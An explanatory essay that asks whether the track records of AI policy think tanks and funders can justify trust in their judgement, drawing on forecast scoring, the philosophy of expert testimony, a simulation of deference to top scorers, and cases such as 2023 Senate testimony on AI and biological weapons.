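# Can the track records of AI policy think tanks and funders justify trust in their judgement?

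## Who gives AI policy advice, and what are we asked to trust?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and institutions that people use to try to steer the development of artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies each write some of it, but much of the thinking comes from outside both. Think tanks, which research and recommend policy from outside government, draft proposals and brief officials, and some also train people whom ministries later hire. Funders, meaning foundations and donor groups, decide which AI policy and safety work gets money. Both make governance judgements, which are views about which rules, commitments, institutions or grants will make AI development go better.

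Few people who receive this advice can check it. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack basic information even about what current AI systems can do, and that government bodies usually have little in-house expertise. An official in that position can't redo the analysis, but she can in principle look at the adviser's track record, meaning the checkable history of its forecasts, recommendations and decisions, compared with what happened. How much she learns from it depends on what she is trusting the adviser to get right.

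### The advisers

Some advisers are research institutes that specialise in technology or security. GovAI, which had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, comments on the safety frameworks in which AI companies state what level of risk they will not accept from their models. One of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which details how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. GovAI also lends staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, and estimates that about 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving.

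The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University works mostly on AI and national security. CSET's *Our Research* lists published reports, graphics and expert testimony among the centre's products, and according to its *Funding Policy*, its agenda comes partly from questions that policymakers send in. RAND is a much older American research organisation with long ties to the defence establishment, and it has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND interview, the centre's director, Sella Nevo, describes advising both the US government and the leading AI companies on data centres that could withstand attack by a hostile state. RAND says the centre's governance work also includes drafting and critiquing specific legal options.

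General think tanks cover AI as one subject among many. The Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, in Washington, publishes research meant to inform both public debate and policy. Its scholars also write for newspapers and give radio interviews, which reach officials as well as the public. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, and Chatham House in London approach AI from foreign and security policy. For instance, CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* argues that voluntary AI frameworks have left governance questions unresolved, then discusses competition with Beijing.

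Other groups start out suspicious of the industry. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, opposes commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI in 2021, and one of its staff testified before a New York City Council committee in October 2026. AlgorithmWatch, a European group, investigates how automated systems affect people and builds tools for assessing their impact on fundamental rights.

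The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington starts from the opposite worry. Its mission, according to its *Brussels Can’t Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations* (2025), is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. Posts on ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation Blog* in autumn 2026 opposed slowing AI development, doubted that a government-mandated kill switch would work, and urged the EU to pause new AI rules.

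Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025. Public-interest funding in Europe is far smaller in the figures at hand. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) gives the fund's own new funding for 2025 as €2.4 million.

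Funders mostly reach governments indirectly, through the organisations they pay for (Coefficient Giving is one of GovAI's donors), but sometimes they do so more directly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators leading the Senate's AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp treat this as a demonstration of direct influence. The placement does show access, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich acted on it.

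### Four things an adviser may be trusted for

The simplest kind of judgement is predicting events. GovAI researchers have forecast how many AI models through 2028 will exceed various thresholds of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Regulators care because some rules apply only to models above such a threshold. After 2028, someone can count the models and check how close the forecast was, so a track record tests this kind of judgement directly.

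Claims that a policy will cause a result are harder to test. In December 2026 ITIF argued that the EU's habit of regulating AI technologies before they reach the market undermines innovation, discourages investment and leaves Europe behind its competitors. Three years earlier Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had told a journalist that the evidence shows self-regulation by technology companies doesn't work. The two organisations want nearly opposite things from lawmakers, but their claims are hard to test for the same reason. Europe may well lag, but showing that regulation is the cause requires a comparison with a Europe that regulated less, which nobody can observe. What would have happened if governments had acted differently is called the counterfactual, and track records can test causal claims only as well as someone can estimate it.

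Choosing where to put money or effort takes another kind of judgement. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Resolution could do excellent research and the grant could still have been a poor choice, if the money would have done more elsewhere. In announcing its change of name, Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledged that funders get little correction: a company that keeps losing money eventually shuts, but no such mechanism moves charitable money towards better uses. The funder picks its causes by their importance, their neglect by other donors and the prospects for progress. Where the goal is to lower the chance of catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful and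 relies more on intermediate goals and ranking. A long run of grants, failures included, can still provide some evidence of a funder's judgement, but a single grant provides much less.

Finally, policy advice depends on how the adviser weighs values. Müller and Spielkamp favour an approach in which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. They contrast this with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. No event in 2030 or 2040 will show either position to be correct. A track record can show whether an adviser applies its values consistently, and whether the factual claims it makes alongside them are accurate. For example, Müller and Spielkamp also say that attention to speculative catastrophes draws resources away from present harms, and a researcher could measure whether it does.

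Real policy advice mixes predictions, causal claims, priorities and value judgements. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, ITIF (2023) published a statement by its vice president, Daniel Castro, saying that lawmakers should have waited. Castro judged badly conceived legislation to be at least as risky as badly conceived technology, and thought technology was usually easier to fix. He predicted that the law would have unintended consequences, which is also a causal claim because the law itself has to produce them. His advice also involves a choice about where lawmakers should spend their effort, and it rests on a view about how much harm from unregulated AI is worth tolerating for faster progress. If his predictions come true, readers will have some evidence of his skill as a forecaster, but no evidence about whether they should tolerate that much harm.

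### Influence and accuracy

Advisers advertise their influence. In the July 2026 interview, Nevo calls the centre at RAND "pivotal" to US policy and to the security of AI companies. RAND, in its introduction, credits Nevo's work on protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) with setting a standard that many leading companies now use. The AI Now Institute describes its invitation to the Federal Trade Commission as an honour that recognised the significance of its work. These are claims that somebody took the advice, or at least asked for it. They don't show that the advice was right, though using the word "impact" tends to obscure that difference.

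The same slippage appears among funders. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger admits he has struggled for years to state the organisation's track record crisply, then lists its biggest wins. The global health win is an outcome, more than 100,000 lives saved, while the AI win is that the funder "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and its grantees went on to do field-defining work. That may be true and important, but it measures the field's growth and the funder's part in it, not whether AI development is going better as a result.

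Adoption is some evidence of quality when the adopter can check the advice. A security team at an AI company has engineers who can see whether RAND's guidance makes sense, and the company pays for any controls that turn out to be useless. A legislator with two overworked aides faces the scarcity of expertise that Garfinkel describes, so adoption there mostly shows that the advice was persuasive, timely or convenient. Politics also affects whose advice is adopted. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps and finds that the "Pragmatists" shape the text of bills while staying out of campaigns, and that the "AI Ethics" camp has influence without any political spending. Because who gets heard depends on such factors as well as on who is right, advice that every government ignored may have been correct.

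### Before and after the fact

A decision can also look different depending on whether we judge it ex ante, by how sound it was given what the adviser could know at the time, or ex post, by how things turned out.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, then a side project of some students connected with a Stanford initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme is now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If the aim was to build the field, the grant looks very successful in hindsight. It's less clear how good the decision was at the time, because Berger writes in his letter that the funding of that period felt highly speculative. The grant may have been a shrewd bet on able students in a field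 short of people, or luck. Berger picked the example in 2026, knowing how it came out. To judge whether it was luck, we would need to compare it with the other small speculative grants of those years, including any that failed.

The letter also contains an admission of error, which is rarer. Berger writes that people who expected very capable AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than Berger has, and that in each of the last few years part of Berger expected progress to slow. This admission is useful, but Berger calls the expectation "implicit", and without a number nobody can say how wrong it was.

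### Keeping score

One remedy, used by psychologists and weather forecasters, is to state forecasts as probabilities and score them afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* argues for this on the grounds that when officials rely on vague judgements, it is hard to tell after a disaster whether they could have foreseen it, and the public has little guidance on whom to trust and how much.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who gives an AI bill an 80% chance of passing scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a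 useful benchmark. It is stricter than it looks, because an adviser's 80% forecasts score worse than 0.25 if fewer than 65% of those events occur.

The score reflects both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so if an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For example, suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 bills, of which 50 pass. Forecaster A gives every bill a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives 50 bills an 80% chance and the other 50 a 20% chance; 40 of the first group pass and 10 of the second. Forecaster C sorts the bills exactly as B does, but gives the two groups 95% and 5%.

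| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C: 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of those bills that passed; for C it is (0.95 − 0.80)². Resolution is the average squared gap between the share that passed in each group and the share that passed overall, here (0.80 − 0.50)². The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were, which is 0.25 when half the events happen. A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are not useful. C knows as much as B but overstates it, and a reader who has seen C's record can correct for that.

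Because of the uncertainty term, advisers' scores can be compared fairly only if the advisers forecast the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. An adviser who forecasts only, each week, that Congress won't pass a sweeping AI law in the next week can score very well for years.

It also needs forecasts that can be proved wrong. In July 2026 Nevo said that AI models able to compromise an entire business network by themselves, with no skill required of the person directing them, could spread within the next year. This is a serious warning from someone well placed to give it, and it has a deadline. But it gives no probability and doesn't define "spread" or "no skill". If it happens by July 2027, readers will remember that RAND predicted it, but if it doesn't, the forecast won't have been wrong, because Nevo said only that it could happen.

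## Can someone who is not an expert judge experts by their past results?

Even if every adviser published forecasts with probabilities and deadlines, an official choosing between two of them would still face an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form. He asks whether a novice can have good reasons for believing one of two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own in their field, or none she trusts enough to use, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide.

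The philosopher John Hardwig wrote that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that she lacks them, but thinks she may still have reasons to believe that one of two experts has the better case. He considers five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts offer, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the two experts' past records.

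### Arguments, credentials and interests

Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in judging who is more expert. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them, and she is also badly placed to see how strongly they support the conclusion. She can still watch whether one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections standing. Goldman takes that as a modest sign of greater expertise, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later survey of the problem, gives this sign no substantial weight, since a quack may perform as well as a real expert or better. Grundmann's view seems right for AI policy, where a think tank can pick its witness for a hearing partly for fluency.

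In Goldman's view, the people who award a credential, such as a degree or a post, certify that the candidate has mastered methods and facts they themselves accept. The AI governance jobs that many former GovAI fellows hold are credentials in this sense. They show that employers in the field approve of the fellows, but they do not help an official judge whether the field as a whole is mistaken.

Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published research on new cancer drugs by sponsor. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The companies didn't necessarily bend the results, because they may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well. But knowing the sponsor would still have gone a long way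 towards predicting the conclusion. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole research community shares, for example when its members overstate their evidence to outsiders to win funds. Any colleague the novice consults for a second opinion is then likely to have the same bias.

### Counting experts

She might simply go with the majority. Goldman's objection is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers don't make the guru any more likely to be right, and some probability shows that milder deference can be just as empty. Suppose an official thinks that an expert, X, would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the official should multiply the odds again by:

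P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is false)

If Y works separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 4, and together they raise the odds sixteenfold. If Y copies X every time, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement raises the odds only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, either because Y has separate evidence or because Y examines X's reasons and might catch a mistake.

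Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that opinions taken from someone else add no evidence, and gives a qualified defence of weighing views by how many people hold them. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, set out the reasoning, which is that followers have usually chosen whom to follow. People who repeat a weather forecaster's prediction may know no meteorology, but they may know which forecasters have been right before, so their agreement should raise a newcomer's confidence in the forecaster and so in the forecast.

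Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that another opinion counts only to the extent that we couldn't have predicted it, a rule that accommodates both sides. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person who judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If the millions call a chicken male and the one calls it female, an onlooker should consider male and female about equally likely, because one strut-watcher's verdict is enough to predict all the others. Under this rule, Coady's followers do count when we first learn whom they have chosen to follow, but the forecasts they repeat after that add nothing.

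This helps an official who receives an open letter about AI with forty signatures. If the same forty organisations sign most such letters, she could have predicted the list from the first few names. She would learn much more from the signature of a group that normally opposes such proposals, for example ITIF's on a letter calling for binding rules, than from another ten from the usual signers.

Before counting expert opinions, a non-expert also has to decide who is an expert. In a conference discussion about when to defer, Lewis and Habryka (2018) use the existence of God as an example. Most theologians believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, do. Someone with enough choice of group can get whatever answer they want. On AI regulation, one could poll machine-learning researchers, economists, lawyers or security analysts, and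 there is no neutral way to decide which group's majority matters.

### The eclipse

Goldman writes that past records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice seems unable to mark an expert's old answers, because by definition she doesn't know the right ones. Goldman's solution is that whether a statement is esoteric, or beyond a novice's ability to check, depends on the time and the novice's position. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's claims of this sort repeatedly turn out true, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without having any idea what it is.

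Likewise, a car owner who can't say what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. Goldman adds that many such successes are hard to attribute to luck because the expert picked one answer from a huge number, such as one medicine out of tens of thousands or one series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. By contrast, if a thousand people guess at ten even-odds questions, about one will get all ten right. An AI forecast of a quantity or a date is therefore a better test of the forecaster than a forecast only of whether a bill will pass.

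He argues that once a few experts have proved themselves, novices can reasonably trust the people those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for. Track records therefore also support some of the other four kinds of evidence. But he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because novices can only occasionally find out the records of the experts they are judging. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

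### Which AI policy claims become checkable?

Non-experts can check some AI policy predictions as easily as they can check the prediction of an eclipse. They can see whether a legislature has passed a bill, or a company has published a promised safety document, by a stated date. GovAI's forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold of training compute are almost as easy to check, though the count depends on developers disclosing the figures or outsiders being able to estimate them.

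Technical advice is more like the mechanic's repair. RAND's guidance on protecting model weights recommends defences that a company can test by hiring people to try to break in. The wider claim that a company needs such expensive defences is much harder to check. Levy (2024) gives a similar example in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. A driver whose new brake pads work can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but may not know whether the car needed them. Much AI safety advice is about prevention, and five years without a theft of model weights could mean that the defences were good or that nobody capable tried.

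Causal claims, such as ITIF's claims about European regulation, stay esoteric because even specialists may never agree on what would have happened otherwise. Warnings of unlikely catastrophes are hard to judge for a different reason. An adviser who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 0.1% both expect no catastrophe, so if none comes, observers learn very little about which of them was right.

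For these reasons Grundmann thinks that track records have "very tight limitations". They suit astrophysics but not politics or history, where experts generally can't make predictions of the right kind. Grundmann would have laypeople rely on agreement among scientists instead, provided that science selects its members well, through training, open competition, room for rival positions and rewards for critical thinking. That is a sensible fallback in climate science, but AI policy has no comparable way of selecting its members. A group with a funder can open a think tank, and journalists and committees may then describe its staff as experts.

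Vague wording makes still more claims impossible to check. In the 2018 discussion, Habryka said he had heard that when Open Philanthropy asked specialists how likely various risks were, they often gave answers such as "very high" and couldn't say whether they meant 50% or 70%.

### Are experts any better than novices?

A more radical objection is that there may be little expertise to find. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, by Mizrahi, builds on a 2013 paper that drew on experiments in decision-making, diagnosis and forecasting. The 2013 paper argued that, under uncertainty, experts often do no better than novices, or even than chance. Nobody would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time, the argument goes, so we should not trust experts with a similar record.

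In the later paper, Mizrahi searched a database of academic articles and found 17 relevant studies of experts and novices, none of which reported that expertise makes people immune to cognitive biases. In other studies, estate agents valuing property relied too heavily on an initial figure, as students did, and professional philosophers' moral judgements changed with the order in which they read the cases.

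The studies Mizrahi cites have more mixed results than the conclusion suggests. In one, clinicians were less prone than students to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In another, experts comparing fingerprints resisted misleading context better than novices. The argument also depends on the premise that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are free of the biases novices have. That premise is too strong. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased but still useful. Even an adviser who is right 55% of the time on even-odds questions provides a little evidence.

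Seidel called Mizrahi's 2013 argument self-undermining, and the same charge would apply here if the case against experts relied on what experts on cognition say. Mizrahi answers that it relies on their experiments, and that accepting an experimental result differs from taking somebody's word. To the objection that we have no alternative to expert opinion, Mizrahi replies that a hammer doesn't become a good tool for fixing phones just because it is the only one available, and that medicine does have alternatives. For example, a computerised model has beaten clinical judgement at diagnosing fever in young children.

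Both replies strengthen the case for keeping records. Scoring an adviser's forecasts is also a way to test people without taking their word, and the reason to use the fever model is that it did better on cases with known answers. If the average expert performs poorly, an official has more reason to look at individuals, because an average can hide a few very good ones. But AI policy has few settled cases on which to test anyone.

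### Giving up on the novice's problem

Levy accepts that the five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people already use them. But he argues that a novice who is really at a loss can't use them to reach justified trust, because applying them well takes the expertise she lacks. To discount experts who copy one another, for example, she has to know how much copying is normal. A biologist rightly takes a good deal of evolutionary theory on trust, and outsiders can't easily tell this from groupthink.

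Judging experts by their records is difficult because it is hard to know what counts as success. During the Covid pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of lockdowns to public health. Such harms are hard to add up even long afterwards. For example, one estimate attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries to the 2008 recession, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy notes that mortality is one of the easiest outcomes to measure. If specialists can't settle the matter, a novice who tries to is passing judgement in a field where they lack competence, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing when experts do it.

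In his account, people in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts a researcher with a post at one, and a climate sceptic does the same with different institutions. He adds that if track records were useful in a dispute, people would already have used them. A clear record ends the argument, so the remaining disputes are those where the record is unclear or one side has worked to obscure it.

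That is a strong point about climate change, which people have argued over for decades. It is weaker for AI policy, because the field is young and officials can't have used track records that nobody has compiled. Looking only at disputes that persist also understates how useful track records are, because it leaves out the disputes that track records have settled.

Levy would change novices' surroundings rather than give them advice. When people began trading with others they didn't know personally, societies developed trade associations and stock exchanges to take over the role of reputation. He wants similar mechanisms to make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. Public scoring of forecasts could be one, although he doesn't propose it. If two advisers agree beforehand on what will count as success, the official doesn't have to decide it afterwards. She still has to trust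 whoever keeps the score, but that takes much less trust than accepting either adviser's view of AI.

### When experts follow the best scorers

So far the difficulty has been in getting hold of records or making sense of them. Huang, in *Track Records*, removes both obstacles in a computer simulation and finds that records can still mislead. The simulated agents are a community of scientists who want to know how often a coin lands heads. The coin stands for any proportion that researchers might estimate, such as the chance of a natural disaster. Six answers are possible, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and each agent spreads its confidence over them. In every round:

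1. Each agent predicts the chance of heads, tosses the coin once and gets a score. The average of its scores so far is its track record, which everyone can see.
2. It revises its opinion in the light of the toss. A perfect reasoner would apply Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Huang adds random error, more for some agents than for others, so that some are better scientists.
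3. It picks informants from the top of the ranking. The choosiest agents listen to the top 5% of the community and the most open-minded to the top half.
4. It mixes the two sources: new opinion = c × its own result + (1 − c) × the average of its informants' previous opinions. The weight c differs between agents and can be anything from 0 to 1.

Agents hear their informants' conclusions but never see the informants' coin tosses. Huang subtracts the usual Brier score from 1, so higher is better. An agent who predicts a 30% chance of heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails, compared with usual Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.09.

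Huang also runs a baseline in which c is 1 for everybody. These agents still rank one another and name the ones they would trust, but they ignore those agents' beliefs. Huang runs each version 600 times, for 100 rounds each time, and measures how accurate the agents' beliefs about the coin are and how closely an agent's standing in the community matches its accuracy.

In the baseline, where agents ignore one another, standing has almost nothing to do with accuracy at first, but the two quickly become correlated as the records grow. When agents listen to the top scorers, the correlation is much weaker and average accuracy is lower. This is surprising because the agents have complete and correct records of everyone's predictions. Huang reports the differences as curves and doesn't put a number on them.

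One reason is that early records are mostly luck. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and two forecasters predict the same ten tosses, then in about 15% of cases the one who always says 50% will score better than the one who correctly says 70%. The other reason is that the lucky agents in the simulation attract listeners straight away, so their errors spread.

Longer records don't correct this, because by the time the records are long, the agents have come to agree, and records can distinguish people only if they disagree. Huang's example is a coin with a 70% chance of heads and two agents who put it at 70% and 72%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.02² = 0.0004. Even if both agents forecast the same tosses, it takes about 2,100 tosses for that gap to be as large as the typical effect of luck on the difference between their average scores. For forecasters who say 70% and 50%, it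 takes about 21.

Huang then tests the explanation by removing one part at a time. In one variant, the agents listen to nobody until round 51. In the other, half of them choose their informants at random, which reduces the leaders' influence.

| Version | Average accuracy | Match between standing and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: ignore others' opinions | Better than listening from the start | Strong once records lengthen |
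| Listen to top scorers from the start | Worse than the baseline | Much weaker |
| Listen only from round 51 | Improves greatly once listening begins | As strong as the baseline at round 51, then weaker |
| Half choose informants at random | Modest improvement on listening from the start | Improved, but weaker than the baseline |

Patience works better than random listening, which sometimes leads agents to take advice from poor forecasters. But patience is hard to arrange because checkable results may be rare or expensive. Random listening is also hard to arrange, because each scientist does better individually by listening to the top scorers, even if the community needs some who don't.

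Other models give more encouraging results. In one by Bruner and Holman (2022), agents learn whom to consult by slow trial and error, and see results only for those they consulted. The unreliable agents end up consulting the reliable ones, who study the world themselves. Huang attributes the difference partly to the slow learning, because the long period of nearly random choices keeps the community from settling too early.

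### Does the model fit AI policy?

Huang's agents are the experts themselves. An official who reads everyone's record does no harm by following the best scorer if no expert copies her opinion. But she can be misled if her advisers have already adjusted their views to those of a few prominent colleagues whose early successes were partly luck. Apparent agreement among experts, or high standing among them, then partly reflects the influence of those few.

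A small field whose members read and cite one another is vulnerable to this. In the 2018 discussion, Habryka warned that groups whose members form their opinions mainly from one another's are prone to information cascades, as in market panics. In some respects, people working in AI policy are in a worse position than the simulated agents. Each simulated agent gets its own new evidence every round, while policy analysts often work from the same company reports, draft laws and test results. The simulated agents also all predict the same coin and can't hide a bad prediction, whereas advisers choose what to forecast and which forecasts to mention later.

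In other respects the simulation is too pessimistic. Its agents exchange only conclusions, but a think tank's report usually gives reasons and data, and a colleague who checks them before agreeing adds some independent support. The field also has rival camps, such as those of AI Now and ITIF, which don't defer to each other. Even if each camp settles on its own leaders, large differences remain between the camps. An official can use track records to test differences this large quickly, as with the forecasters who say 50% and 70%. The official will probably learn more by scoring advisers from opposing camps on the same questions than by ranking colleagues who broadly agree.

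Waiting for a long enough record is harder. The figure of fifty rounds is specific to this coin and these settings, but it gives a sense of scale. An adviser who publishes five checkable forecasts a year would take ten years to reach fifty, and governments are writing AI rules now. Independence is easier to arrange. Officials could ask advisers to write down their forecasts before seeing anyone else's, as Huang's baseline agents in effect do, and to record any later revision separately.

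## Why is it hard to tell whether AI policy advice was right?

Much of what governments want from an adviser is a view on what a rule will achieve, which even a long run of independent forecasts would not cover. Advisers are often no better placed than officials to judge this. Someone who has recommended AI rules for ten years may never have found out whether any of them worked, and if so, they have probably learned less from those years than they think.

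### What experience can teach

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how confident people go wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust an experienced person's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs.

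Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could tell a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, from signs that the nurses couldn't at first describe. Infected babies do show early signs, and a nurse sees many babies and soon learns which were ill. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but fails the other condition, because any public sign of where a price is heading would already have moved the price.

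Long-range political forecasting looks worse still. Philip Tetlock's long-running study found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting distant political events. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

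AI policy has some of the same problems. A rule's effects depend on a technology that may change between drafting and enforcement, so earlier rules offer few reliable clues about what new ones will do. Feedback comes late, if at all, and Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an AI policy group in Washington, argues that funders of governance work get none. Confidence doesn't make up for this because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive.

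Kahneman and Klein's argument about intuition also applies to reports that a think tank spends months on, because the conclusions often depend on assumptions chosen by judgement, for example how a company will react to a fine. Without feedback, the think tank's staff can't learn whether they choose well. They may still be experts in some parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be reliable on unpaid invoices and much less so on signs of fraud. Likewise, an AI policy adviser may be excellent at explaining what a draft law requires, which lawyers can check in an afternoon, but no better than an outsider at predicting how the law will affect the industry.

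### Following one recommendation

*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) illustrates how hard it is to find out whether policy advice was good. In it, Jeff Alstott, who works at RAND but was speaking in a personal capacity, urged a US Senate subcommittee to require independent assessments of the most powerful AI models before training, during training and before release. Developers would have to hold back unsafe models until they had fixed the problems.

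Nobody has tried Alstott's advice in full. Six weeks after the hearing, President Biden ordered companies with the most advanced systems to test whether those systems could help with biological or nuclear weapons and to report the results to the government. The order gave no outside assessor the power to stop a release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If those fifteen months achieved little, Alstott can fairly say that the order was not what he advised, and if they went well, opponents can say that his stricter version was unnecessary. Weak enforcement causes the same problem, because an outcome tests only the policy that people carried out.

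Had Congress enacted the whole recommendation, a scorer would still need to estimate the counterfactual. Economists who study minimum wages can compare towns on either side of a state border. AI developers mostly sell the same model everywhere, so if one state makes them test it, customers next door get the tested model too. The two states then look alike even if the rule works. Comparing the periods before and after is no easier, because other things change as well. While Biden's order was in force, companies were writing their own safety policies, the EU was adopting the AI Act and the models were becoming more capable. (Anyone who credits chip export controls with slowing Chinese AI has to separate them from other causes in the same way.)

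Statisticians usually separate the effects of different causes by collecting many cases in which the causes vary separately. AI policy offers few such cases because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and legislatures copy one another's bills. If ten states pass similar laws and each developer responds with one national compliance plan, the ten laws are closer to one case than to ten.

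Delay makes these problems worse. By the time anyone can measure a rule's effects, the models it was meant for may be out of use, and the adviser may have moved to another job and subject.

Good warnings also tend to remove the evidence that they were right. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor whose hunches about which patients would develop typhoid came true because the doctor was spreading the disease. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash between patients. A safety adviser has the opposite problem, because if people act on the warning and the danger passes, the adviser looks like an alarmist.

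Finally, people can change which goal they judge a policy by. Alstott told senators that oversight would protect national security and make American companies more competitive without harming innovation. If such a policy fails at one of these goals, its supporters can judge it by another, and if it succeeds at one, its opponents can do the same. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because people often learn what matters only after a policy starts, but it lets each side interpret almost any result as support for its own view.

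### The warning about biological weapons

In 2023 several people told Congress that AI would make biological weapons easier to develop. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, by RAND's chief executive (Matheny, 2023), listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the uses of AI for which the country was unprepared, but gave no date or probability. Alstott told senators that existing models could already assist non-state groups with attacks that would cause pandemics. Alstott also said that without safeguards, progress would continue until one person could cause a pandemic, but didn't say when.

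The most precise warning came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. The company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could aid biological attacks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that current systems could supply some of the specialised knowledge that attackers can't get from search engines or textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI could supply all of it in two to three years, unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place. The testimony dates from July 2023, so the forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026.

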